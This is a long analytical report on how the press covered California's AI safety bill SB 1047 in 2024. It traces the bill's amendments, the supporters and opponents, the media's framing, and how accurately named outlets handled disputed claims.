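# Press coverage of California's SB 1047 in 2024

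## What the bill said and how its coverage can be judged

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive artificial intelligence models to guard against their models causing a catastrophe. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Both houses of the Legislature had passed it by the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, an early June bulletin from the bill-tracking firm MultiState, described it as the California bill that the AI industry had watched most closely. National papers, technology sites and California newsrooms all covered it, and much of their coverage reported disagreements about what the bill would do.

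Reading the bill could settle many of those disagreements, but its text kept changing. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions between February and September, and a statement about the bill that was true in April could be false by July.

### What the final version required

The duties applied to developers of "covered models". The version that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined these as models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning (further training to change an existing model's behaviour) could also produce a covered model if it was large enough. No model known in mid-2024 met the test. A staff analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), put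 the most advanced models of the time at roughly a tenth of the threshold.

Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and tampering, be able to carry out a "full shutdown" (stopping the model from running), and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a copy, redacted to protect trade secrets and public safety.

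Before releasing the model or putting it to ordinary use, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. From January 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. A senior executive would sign an annual statement of compliance, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general. Developers could not stop employees from taking concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so, and had to offer an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns.

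"Critical harm" had a narrow and rather grim definition:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of loss from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable gravity.

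The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or harm to which the developer's model did not materially contribute.

Only the attorney general could sue a developer for breaking these rules, though an employee who suffered retaliation could ask a court for an injunction. The bill left existing law unchanged, so members of the public could still bring ordinary negligence suits. The attorney general could seek an injunction before any harm occurred, but financial penalties required a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. Penalties were capped at 10 percent of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. Summaries blurred these conditions. *California awaits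 fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the power to sue as applying when a company's AI "causes a catastrophic event", a higher bar than the bill set.

### Who was involved, and when

In California a bill's "sponsor" is often an outside group that promotes it, while the legislator who introduces it is its author. The main parties were these:

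- Scott Wiener, the author, who carried the bill through the Legislature.
- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor and the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI.
- Encode Justice, a co-sponsor, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy.
- Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor, an economic policy group.
- Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill.
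- Y Combinator, a startup accelerator that organised a founders' letter against it.
- The AI companies: OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic proposed changes and, once Wiener had adopted some of them, gave it what IAPP called cautious favour.

Trade associations, the California Chamber of Commerce among them, opposed it too.

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, the date given on FastDemocracy's page on the Act (2024). The Assembly passed it on 28 August with 48 votes in favour. Because the Assembly had changed the text, the bill went back to the Senate, which agreed to the changes the next day by 30 votes to 9, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). The bill reached the governor's desk on 9 September, twenty days before the veto. Legislators amended it five times in the Senate and five times in the Assembly, and the Assembly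 amendments made most of the changes.

### How the text changed

The first column of the table below follows the bill as Wiener introduced it, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The spring column, also used for May, follows the California Legislature's April print of the renamed Act (2024), except for the remedies, which come from a staff analysis of the March version, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Two more versions, dated 30 April and 16 May, preceded the Senate vote. MultiState's list of the provisions replaced by the June amendments indicates that both versions kept the compute test, the clause on similar performance and the stricter safety standard. The June column draws on MultiState and the Assembly committee's analysis, and the August column on the final text.

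| | Introduced, 7 February | Spring, text of 16 April | June amendments (5 and 20 June) | Final, late August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and cost | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance; no cost test | Over 10^26 operations, or enough compute to match or beat a 2024 model of that size; no cost test | 5 June: over 10^26 operations and over $100 million; performance clause deleted. 20 June: state agency may reset the compute figure from 2027 | Same tests as June |
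| Fine-tuning | No threshold; modified copies are "derivative models" | Same | 5 June: whoever fine-tunes with over 25% of the original compute takes on responsibility. 20 June: line moves to 3 × 10^25 operations | 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
| Shutdown of open-weight models | Covers all copies and derivatives in the custody of "a person"; no exception | Same | 5 June: exception for models under open licences. 20 June: derivatives count only if the developer controls them | Covers only training, and models and derivatives that the developer controls |
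| Assurance or care | "Reasonably exclude" dangerous capabilities to escape most duties; "reasonable assurance" in the safety plan | Same | Reasonable assurance, expressly short of certainty | Reasonable care |
| Perjury | Applies to certifying that a model lacks dangerous capabilities | Also applies to annual compliance certificates | Applies to annual and first-release certificates | Removed; signed statements of compliance instead |
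| State agency | Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | Same | 20 June: Division moves to the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member board | No Division; the Agency writes rules and a nine-member board approves them |
| Attorney general | May win penalties, damages, deletion or shutdown; penalties do not require harm | Same | Same | Penalties only for harm or imminent threat; injunctions and damages; no express mention of deletion or shutdown |

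The row on compute and cost matters most for judging early stories. Until 5 June the bill had no dollar threshold, and it covered models that performed as well as a very large one even if they took less computing to train. Critics worried that smaller models would be covered as training methods improved, which was a fair reading of the bill until 5 June but not afterward.

Open-weight models, which most 2024 stories called "open source", have trained parameters that anyone can download and modify. The February definition of full shutdown covered every copy and derivative in the possession of "a person", without saying which person. A developer who had put a model's parameters on the internet could reasonably wonder how to shut down a stranger's copy. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out to remove that worry in June, and its analysts wrote that developers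 need only be able to shut down models they control. But the June definition applied the words "controlled by a developer" only to derivatives, not to the covered model itself. The final text applied them to both. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysts used "kill switch" as a synonym for full shutdown in their paper for the 2 April hearing, so the popular phrase was not an invention of opponents or headline writers.

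The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care is harder for non-lawyers to see. Under reasonable assurance, following the safety plan had to give reasonable grounds to believe that the developer would not produce a dangerous model. Reasonable care instead depends on whether the developer behaved as a sensible developer would have, a standard courts already apply in negligence cases. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, gave that familiarity as one reason for the change. He was a lawyer for one of the sponsors, so his list is an interested party's account, but the final text confirms what it says about reasonable care and perjury.

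Some later changes tightened the bill. The June version required audits starting in 2028, and the final version moved that date to 2026. The final version also required developers to publish their safety plans, while earlier versions required them to send the plans to the state. A story that described the amendments only as weakening the bill would have been incomplete.

The committee papers need to be used with care. The Assembly analysts' paper is valuable because it reproduces the proposed wording in full, but the analysts also defended the bill, calling its requirements "not onerous" and telling the open-source community to "rest easy". They did accept some of the critics' points. They quoted the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint that developers had to certify a model as safe before training it, when there was nothing yet to test. They called that arrangement confusing and abolished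 it. They also doubted whether the original developer could vouch for a model after others had heavily fine-tuned it. By their rough estimate, extra training on about 200,000 tokens (fragments of text) can begin to change a model's behaviour, while GPT-4 was originally trained on some 13 trillion. Coverage is therefore judged here against the text of the bill, and so are officials' descriptions of it.

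### The text on the day

A fair reading compares a story with the version of the bill that was current when it ran. On 19 August, THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) included a critic's objection that the bill covered models of 10^26 operations "or similar performance" and demanded a shutdown of "all derivative models". Both descriptions fit the February text but were outdated when the article ran. The Legislature had deleted the performance clause more than ten weeks earlier, and since 20 June the shutdown duty had covered only derivatives under the developer's control. The critic may well have written the objection in the spring.

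The opposite mistake is to fault a reporter for missing an amendment that did not yet exist. Coverage from mid-August needs particular care because Wiener's side announced the main changes on 15 August, but the amended text is dated 19 August. Reporters writing between those dates could check claims against the announcement but not against the amended bill. July coverage also needs care, because the law firm Orrick (2024) wrote on 19 July that both the Labor Commissioner and the attorney general could seek penalties, while the final text left lawsuits against developers to the attorney general.

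### Frames and false balance

Coverage of SB 1047 can be judged on its framing as well as its accuracy. In the definition most widely used in media research, from Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993), a writer frames a situation by selecting some aspects of it and making them prominent, and so suggests what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it and what to do about it. Two reporters could both describe the bill accurately, yet one could present it as a precaution against weapons of mass destruction and the other as a burden on California's most successful industry.

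In *Spiral of Cynicism* (1997), Joseph Cappella and Kathleen Hall Jamieson drew a distinction that is useful for judging coverage of a legislative fight. An issue frame focuses on what a policy would do and why, while a strategy frame focuses on who is fighting whom, their tactics, and who is winning. In their experiments, people who read strategy-framed news became more cynical about politics. Strategy stories can be good journalism, and the lobbying over SB 1047 was newsworthy, but a reporter can write a long story about it without mentioning the bill's $100 million threshold.

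False balance means presenting two claims as equally supported when the evidence favours one. The classic study, *Balance as Bias* (2004) by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, examined how four leading American newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. Just over half of the sampled stories gave roughly equal attention to human causes and natural variation, although climate scientists overwhelmingly accepted a human contribution.

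The idea of false balance applies only partly to SB 1047. Reporters could check the bill's text to see whether it required developers to swear to anything under penalty of perjury, so a story that presented this only as one side's view against the other's would be falsely balanced. Claims that the bill would drive companies out of California were forecasts that no text could settle, and printing opposing forecasts side by side may have been the most honest way to cover them.

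### Four grades for a disputed claim

For claims that the text could settle, four grades describe how a story handled them:

1. The outlet states the claim in its own voice.
2. The outlet quotes or attributes the claim and prints no reply.
3. The outlet quotes the claim and prints a reply from the other side.
4. The outlet compares the claim with the text of the bill and tells readers the result.

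The grade records how an outlet handled a claim, not whether the claim is true. An outlet that correctly describes a provision in its own voice has done its job. Stating a false claim the same way is the worst outcome, because readers have no sign that anyone disputes it. Grades 1 and 2 are both "unchecked claims". Grade 3 is better, though it can become false balance when the outlet could have looked up the answer.

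Suppose an invented newspaper, the Bay Courier, runs a story on 25 June 2024 about a startup founder who fears that she would need a state licence to train a model. The story gets grade 1 if it describes SB 1047 as a bill "which would make startups obtain a state licence", grade 2 if it only quotes her fear, and grade 3 if it adds a line from Wiener's office that the bill contains no licensing scheme. For grade 4, the reporter reads the 20 June version and finds that it applies only to models costing over $100 million to train, that developers must file a safety plan with the state but need nobody's approval to begin training, and that from 2028 they would need a private auditor's certificate before release. The founder is wrong about the licence, but a careful reporter would still mention the certificate because it is the closest thing in the bill to what she fears.

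Supporters' claims can be checked against the text in the same way. If an aide told the Courier that startups were exempt, the text would not quite support that either. The bill exempted no class of company. Coverage depended on the cost of the model, so a startup that spent $150 million on training would have been covered.

No published study appears to have systematically sampled stories about SB 1047 and counted their frames or errors. This report relies instead on a reading of named stories, which can establish that an outlet printed a claim on a given day and how it handled that claim, but not what share of all coverage did the same.

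## February to May 2024: a landmark bill with few critics in the news

On 13 September 2023, five months before introducing SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener announced its predecessor, SB 294. It was an "intent bill", which sets out what a legislator hopes to enact and cannot advance until someone fills in the text. In his office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, he asked for comments over the autumn and promised a full version by January. The outline already included a computing-power threshold, safety testing, disclosure to the state, liability for developers who failed to take precautions, and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small companies.

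TIME was the first to report on SB 294 and called the bill "light on details". It was less than three pages long and gave no figure for the threshold. Wiener had not decided whether companies or individual staff should be liable, and he told the magazine that no state agency could yet enforce the rules. The San Francisco Chronicle also covered the outline, in a story that the government-technology site GovTech republished as *AI Bill Could Create State Agency to Regulate the Tech*. According to an editor's note there, the bill reached the Senate Rules Committee before it was withdrawn. Neither the two news stories nor Wiener's announcement mentioned perjury or a duty to be able to shut models down, provisions that opponents later attacked.

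### The introduction stories

The full bill appeared in February. The main national report was The Washington Post's *California Lawmaker Unveils Landmark AI Bill* (2024), which the trade site Data Center Knowledge syndicated on 12 February. In the reporters' account, the problem was years of inaction by Congress, which had left a gap that suited the tech industry and that California might fill, as it had with its 2018 privacy law.

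The reporters worked from a copy of the bill. They accurately wrote that companies would have to test new models for "unsafe" behaviour, protect them against hacking, build them so that they could be shut down completely, and tell the state's Department of Technology about their tests and safeguards. They were less accurate in writing that the attorney general could sue if the technology caused "critical harm", because the February text allowed penalties even for violations that had harmed nobody.

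Besides Wiener, the Post quoted an elections expert at the Brennan Center, a lobbyist for the software industry group BSA who wanted a national law, a Republican congressman and Josh Albrecht, co-founder of the AI startup Imbue. None of them criticised the bill. Albrecht was glad that people were "thinking about this at all", and by the April hearing the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed Imbue among the bill's supporters. The reporters predicted criticism from "a large section of Silicon Valley" and noted that some startups and venture capitalists disliked rules aimed at large models, but named nobody who held that view. That omission is forgivable in a story about a new bill. They also reported that the Center for AI Safety had helped to draft the bill, a fact missing from the next two stories.

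KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, followed on 16 February with *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*, a survey of AI legislation. It also presented Congress as the problem, opening with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking senators for new laws in 2023 and their failure to pass any. KQED's line about the attorney general was almost the same as the Post's and had the same flaw. To explain what safety testing meant, KQED quoted a passage of the bill about weapons of mass destruction, but that passage gives the reasons for regulating and doesn't explain what a developer had to test.

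KQED quoted mild criticism from Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor at UC Berkeley, under the label "The opposing view". He thought guidelines of this type were good but was unsure how effective they would be, and he would have preferred federal action.

Albergotti (2024) interviewed only Wiener for the news site Semafor. *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI*, an edited interview published on 23 February, again contrasted the state with a slow Washington. It described the bill's duties only as "strict regulations" meant to make very large models safer, but Albergotti's questions were more sceptical than anything in the other two stories. He asked why regulation was needed when fear of lawsuits already made companies restrict their models. Wiener replied that some labs took safety less seriously than others. Wiener, the bill's author, was also the article's only source on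 its reception. He said he had expected people to yell at him about the bill, but they had not, and more of them seemed angry about his proposal to limit the speed of new cars.

All three pieces used issue frames and described a contest between Sacramento and Washington. The "innovation versus safety" stories began in June.

### What reporters took from the press release

Some of the language in these stories also appears in the February announcement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. The word "landmark" is weak evidence of borrowing. The announcement uses it once, in a quotation from the head of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors. The Post called the bill a "landmark proposal" in its own voice, but it also called some Supreme Court cases "landmark" later in the same story,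 so this may just be ordinary newspaper usage.

Claims about startups are easier to trace. Wiener's office wrote that the bill "creates no new obligations for startups", and KQED said the testing rules were for the biggest models, "not the wee startups". MultiState's trade newsletter *California's Focus on AI Development*, from the same month, said smaller startups would develop models "unconstrained by bureaucracy". Both outlets stated the exemption as fact (grade 1), but the bill's text did not support it. Under the February bill's performance clause, a startup that found a cheap way to match the leading models would have been covered. The announcement mentioned $100 million only as an estimate of what a model at the computing threshold would cost, and the figure was not yet a condition in the bill.

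MultiState otherwise described the duties more fully than any of the news stories, including the annual certificates and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. But it left out the performance clause and expected the computing threshold to cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. In May, The Dispatch's *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California* (2024) gave estimates that put GPT-4 at about a fifth of the threshold and Gemini Ultra at about half.

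The Post did not mention the startup exemption. The Post, KQED and Semafor all left out the announcement's endorsements from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers. Their reporters did their own interviews, though nobody they interviewed opposed the bill.

### Objections online and in committee

The policy analyst Dean Ball attacked the bill the week Wiener introduced it, in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He concluded correctly from the performance clause that the bill could apply to startups. He also argued that it would effectively outlaw new open-source models, and that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony. He was mistaken about the felony, because perjury requires a knowing falsehood, though he had warned readers that he was not a lawyer. Startups, open source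 and perjury became the main subjects of the investors' campaign that summer.

Ball's post spread through a link on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long weekly reviews of AI news, went through the bill himself in *On the Proposed California SB 1047* and criticised Ball's reading. Ball replied in Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*. In April, Marginal Revolution published an email from Ball, *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), that called parts of the bill "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law".

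Reporters could also have found organised opposition in the public record by then. In their analysis for the 2 April hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysts listed nine opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group. A coalition of trade associations objected that having to certify a model as safe before training it was a catch-22. The analysts answered that a developer only had to determine whether it could rule out dangerous abilities, and could still train the model under safeguards if it could not. The Chamber of Progress complained of "speculative fiction about imagined threats".

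Two Senate committees approved the bill in April, Weil (2024) noted in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*. Weil, writing for the legal site Lawfare, thought the bill too weak and wanted developers to be liable for harm even when they had been careful. In *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047*, Mowshowitz (2024) wrote that argument over the bill intensified sharply in the week of 2 May. He attributed this to a claim he thought was wrong, that legislators had "fast tracked" the bill. In *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, for the magazine Asterisk, he wrote that the bill had attracted little attention until then, despite write-ups in the Chronicle and the Post.

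The quality of the objections varied. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* joked that people on Twitter thought the bill would ban open-source AI, or all AI, or anything "more complicated than a toaster". Jeremy Howard, who runs the research lab Answer.AI, made a more serious case in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), a submission to the bill's authors on 29 April. He argued that the maker of a general-purpose tool cannot ensure that nobody misuses it, so liability for misuse would leave only big companies able to build such tools. He wanted the state to regulate uses of AI instead. Howard was writing for himself, and his co-founder, Eric Ries, had praised the bill in Wiener's February announcement, so a reporter could have found both sides of the disagreement among developers at one small company.

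In May, the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development and includes IBM and Meta, published *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. The group raised the problem of shutting down downloaded copies of AI models and asked legislators to limit developers' duties to cases where they have control. The June amendments partly met this request.

Little of this reached the news pages. The political magazine The Dispatch ran a long critique on 14 May, but as an opinion column. The column quoted and rejected Wiener's phrase "common-sense safety standards", set out the performance clause, and argued that much of the bill probably violated the First Amendment.

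### Wiener's letter of 20 May

Wiener answered the critics the day before the Senate vote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024). He wrote that he was responding to "a flurry of posts on social media", some thoughtful and some inaccurate. He said that the bill did not ban any model, require a licence, allow private lawsuits or threaten anyone with prison for training a model, and that nobody had fast-tracked it. Its only criminal penalties, he wrote, were for perjury, which he described as intentionally lying to the government.

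Most of this matches the spring text. But Wiener said the shutdown duty applied only while a model remained in the original developer's possession, which the spring text did not clearly state. The June amendments only partly resolved this.

Wiener was more careful about startups than his office had been in February. He said the "vast majority" would be exempt from the requirements, and he mentioned the performance clause. He also accepted that some people had raised concerns in good faith about small developers and academics, and said he was considering changes to the definitions of covered models and derivative models. Both definitions changed in June. The letter contained most of what a reporter needed for a story about the dispute: the claims, a reply to each, and Wiener's admission that his bill needed work.

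### The Senate vote

The next day the Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. Stories devoted to the vote are hard to find. One of the sponsors, Economic Security California Action (2024), issued a statement that gave the count and used the word "landmark". A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *California senate passes SB 1047 32 Y*, opened with links to posts on X. One reply called the bill "monumentally stupid", and another wondered whether people would move away.

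The Associated Press covered the bill on 30 May, in a round-up that Fortune published. Nguyễn (2024), in *California's push for measures targeting AI discrimination and deepfakes*, gave SB 1047 two paragraphs, after sections on discrimination and on actors' likenesses. She did not name the bill, its author or the vote count. She explained that very large AI systems would need a "kill switch" and that a new state agency would oversee developers. She wrongly applied the bill's $500 million damage threshold to chemical weapons, for which the test was mass casualties. She wrote that "some of the most renowned AI researchers" supported the measure but mentioned no opponents. The Judiciary Committee had listed nine opposing groups eight weeks earlier, so the AP could have reported them, unlike the Post in February.

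KQED's *California Lawmakers Introduce Measures to Fight AI Discrimination, Deepfakes* carried much the same round-up. Later coverage did include the vote count, for example as background in Campus Technology's September story, *California Passes AI Safety Legislation, Awaits Governor's Signature* (2024). By July the AP had given the bill its own story, which ABC News ran as *California considers unique safety regulations for AI companies*, with tech firms' opposition in the headline.

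### Were opponents "blindsided"?

On 19 June the investment firm a16z published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview with Anjney Midha, one of its partners (Midha, 2024). Midha said it was hard to convey "just how blindsided startups, founders, and the investor community feel". He added that legislators should have been asking founders for their opinions.

If this is a complaint about secrecy, it is wrong. Wiener had published an outline nine months earlier and asked for comments on it, and national and California newsrooms had reported it. At least one investor had noticed. Wiener's office included an approving tweet from Roy Bahat, head of the venture fund Bloomberg Beta, in the 2023 announcement. Wiener told Semafor in February that he had spent nearly a year meeting people with all sorts of views, and in his May letter he invited more of them to get in touch. Other opponents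 did not claim to have been surprised in June. From the New World, a newsletter campaigning against the bill, told readers ahead of a 10 July event that it had "raised red flags" two months before.

The complaint has some merit. In his letter, Wiener called the 2023 document "a detailed outline", but it was less than three pages long and gave no figure for the threshold. Someone who had read all the coverage that September would not have expected the perjury clause or the shutdown duty, and could study them only from February. A founder who followed AI through the general press could easily have reached June without reading about any named opponent of the bill. This is harder to say of investors, because in February the Post had predicted that Silicon Valley would object and had mentioned venture capitalists who disliked the approach.

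## June to September 2024: "innovation versus safety" and a divided Silicon Valley

Opponents of SB 1047 began appearing in news coverage in the first week of June. On 7 June, Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) opened with Silicon Valley entrepreneurs increasing their efforts to stop a bill that they said "could stifle innovation", then described supporters and critics who "jostle for leverage this summer". These lines contained the two frames that dominated coverage until the veto, an issue frame in which California had to choose between innovation and safety, and a strategy frame about a fight. By late August, many headlines had placed that fight inside Silicon Valley.

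Reporters could also have framed the bill around its supporters' motives, as Semafor had two days earlier. Semafor reported that the Center for AI Safety and related groups worried that a re-elected Donald Trump would undo President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required safety audits of powerful models. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), a CalMatters story from August, reported that Wiener made much the same argument. Other stories mentioned the argument too, but rarely as the main point.

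On 26 June, Axios' *California's AI safety squeeze* (2024) described the bill as "pitting some leaders of the state's hottest industry against many of its lawmakers". It also listed three questions that divided the two sides: whether AI can become dangerous to humanity, whether the law should regulate a technology or only its uses, and whether regulation inherently stifles innovation. This list summarises the dispute well, and better than most of the headlines that followed.

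Several newsrooms led with the industry's change of tone. The San Francisco Chronicle, in a story that GovTech also ran as *Some in Industry Push Back Against California's AI Regulations*, wrote that some AI companies had asked for regulation and were now "furious" to be getting it. The New York Times called the reaction an "about-face" in an August story that the NZ Herald also carried. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* opened with the warnings and promises that technology leaders had made in 2023. The charge of inconsistency has some force against OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had all promised governments that they would test their models. But a company can want federal rules and still oppose a state law, as OpenAI said it did.

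### A trade-off that neither side believed in

*Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) ran in Fortune on 26 August with the unusually blunt headline claim that the bill "would either save lives or stifle innovation".

Supporters said the bill would make AI safer without impeding innovation, while opponents said it would hold back innovation and disputed that it would improve safety. Wiener told reporters that the bill would not "in any way impede innovation", and Yoshua Bengio expected it to make AI safer while encouraging innovation. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told KQED that he didn't think the bill would make AI safer. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, wrote to lawmakers that it would "make the AI ecosystem less safe", according to the Associated Press's 2 July story, *California is eyeing legislation that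 would make AI firms ensure their systems* (Nguyễn, 2024).

The headline leaves out the result most people would expect from a safety rule, some innovation and some safety, but some of those who had to weigh the bill did see a tension between the two. Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly committee that approved it in August, told the Los Angeles Times that she wanted guardrails that did not stifle innovation and growth (*This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*, 2024). In September, Governor Newsom talked about keeping California's "dominance" in AI and, in the same remark, about his responsibility to address "more extreme concerns". *Battle rages over US's first binding AI safety bill in California*, published by the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site Context, quotes him. "Innovation versus safety" describes Newsom's problem well, and since the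 decision was his, reporters had a good reason to write about it.

They were also right that innovation and safety can conflict. Tests, audits and safety plans cost money, and a rule against releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk is meant to delay or stop some releases. Wiener's "in any way" is hard to reconcile with that part of his bill. Brice printed critics' predictions alongside the quotation but didn't compare the quotation with the bill's text.

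She also gave a misleading account of the penalties. She said the attorney general could seek up to $50,000 for a first violation, but the cap was $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train.

The opponents' favourite verb, "stifle", appeared with "innovation" in at least eleven news stories between June and September, usually in a prediction attributed to critics. The supporters' stock phrase, "light-touch", appeared in Fortune, Bloomberg, KQED, the Chronicle and The New York Times. Readers could learn both of these verdicts on the bill without learning what it would require developers to do.

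### "Jets vs Sharks"

Six weeks before Brice's story, Fortune had presented the debate over the bill as a feud. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reported on 15 July that Wiener likened the fight between AI safety experts and some of technology's top venture capitalists to "Jets vs Sharks", the rival gangs in *West Side Story*. "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is," Wiener told the magazine.

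Goldman wrote that the image of two gangs fighting over turf "belies the seriousness of the issues", and she spent much of a long story on those issues. She explained the fear of regulatory capture, in which rules end up protecting a few large developers from competition. She also interviewed Yacine Jernite, who was on neither side, a researcher at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. Jernite agreed with the aim of making developers more accountable, but he complained that the drafters had misunderstood who trains large models, because public bodies, philanthropies and coalitions of researchers do it as well as companies. The headline mentioned only the "fierce debate" and the Jets and the Sharks.

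Goldman missed an error in one of Wiener's claims. He had written in a public letter that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". That was wrong in July, because the bill's text at the time allowed penalties for violations that had harmed nobody. Anthropic wrote to Wicks on 23 July asking legislators to end that kind of enforcement. Goldman attributed the claim to Wiener and printed no reply to it, so it is an unchecked claim of the second grade.

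Wiener kept reinforcing the strategy frame. He told Axios in June that some people in technology "just don't want any regulation", and he told the Chronicle that a16z was pushing "disinformation". He had reasons to be angry, but reporters who covered the bill as a fight were often quoting him. In August, Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* cited his "toxic" remark as evidence that the backlash had caught the bill's sponsors off guard.

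Yet Wiener was also the most persistent source of the opposite message, that innovation and safety were compatible. When he announced his August amendments, he said that California could "advance both innovation and safety", which were "not mutually exclusive". He told KQED almost the same thing, and KQED put it in the last paragraph of its story. After the Assembly vote, his statement began "Innovation and safety can go hand in hand". An opinion piece that CalMatters (2024) published in August went further and rejected the idea that the debate was about whether AI companies would stay in California. Readers encountered these statements as one side's talking points, in stories structured as a choice between innovation and safety.

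### "Divided", "riven", but not "civil war"

The major AI companies showed little division over SB 1047 until mid-August. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), published in The Nation on 15 August, reported that none of them supported the bill.

That changed the following week. OpenAI sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill, and Anthropic told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. On 26 August Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, posted that California "should probably pass" it. Headlines about division came with these events:

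- 23 August: Chapman (2024), in *California AI bill divides Silicon Valley*, for the news agency AFP.
- 27 August: Business Insider's *Why California's AI safety bill is driving a wedge through Silicon Valley* (2024), which found "deep schisms among tech leaders".
- 28 August: Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024).
- 29 August: Bloomberg Law's *California Passes AI Safety Bill That Divided Tech Leaders* (2024).

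In September the Financial Times wrote that the bill "has riven Silicon Valley", in an explainer that The Irish Times also ran as *Will California pass an AI law that is dividing Silicon Valley?* (2024). The Washington Examiner used similar language in its headline, *What to know about regulation bill splitting California tech community*. NPR still used "divided" in its 30 September story on the veto, which MPR News carried as *California Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill that divided Silicon Valley* (2024).

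Press coverage in 2024 usually used the word "divided" for the fight over SB 1047. Some writers used more martial language. Tech Brew (2024), a trade newsletter, described "a showdown" brewing in July, KQED wrote of an "open battle", and Goldman interpreted Wiener's imagery as a "gang war". No major outlet appears to have called the fight a "civil war" that year. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) applied that phrase to the conflicting worldviews of Anthropic and OpenAI, long after the bill had died.

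Bloomberg's coverage shows how headlines can lead readers to expect different things from similar text. Ghaffary (2024) reported the Assembly vote for Bloomberg on 28 August, and Fortune ran the story as *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing 'severe harm'*. A day later, Bloomberg Law used the headline about divided tech leaders for a version that opened with nearly the same three paragraphs, updated for the final Senate vote. Fortune's headline led readers to expect an account of how California meant to prevent severe harm, while Bloomberg Law's led them to expect a dispute within the industry.

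The dispute was real, and it divided some groups in unexpected ways. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and often grouped with them as a "godfather" of AI, opposed it, as did Ng and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers, ended up on the opposite side from OpenAI. Safety advocates also disagreed with one another. On 9 August Semafor reported that Anthropic's proposed amendments had put it in conflict with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk whose founder Jaan Tallinn had provided Anthropic's initial funding. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that Anthropic was acting "like any other AI corporation". Some staff disagreed with their employers. A researcher at a leading company told Lovely that colleagues who worked on safety seemed broadly to support the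 bill.

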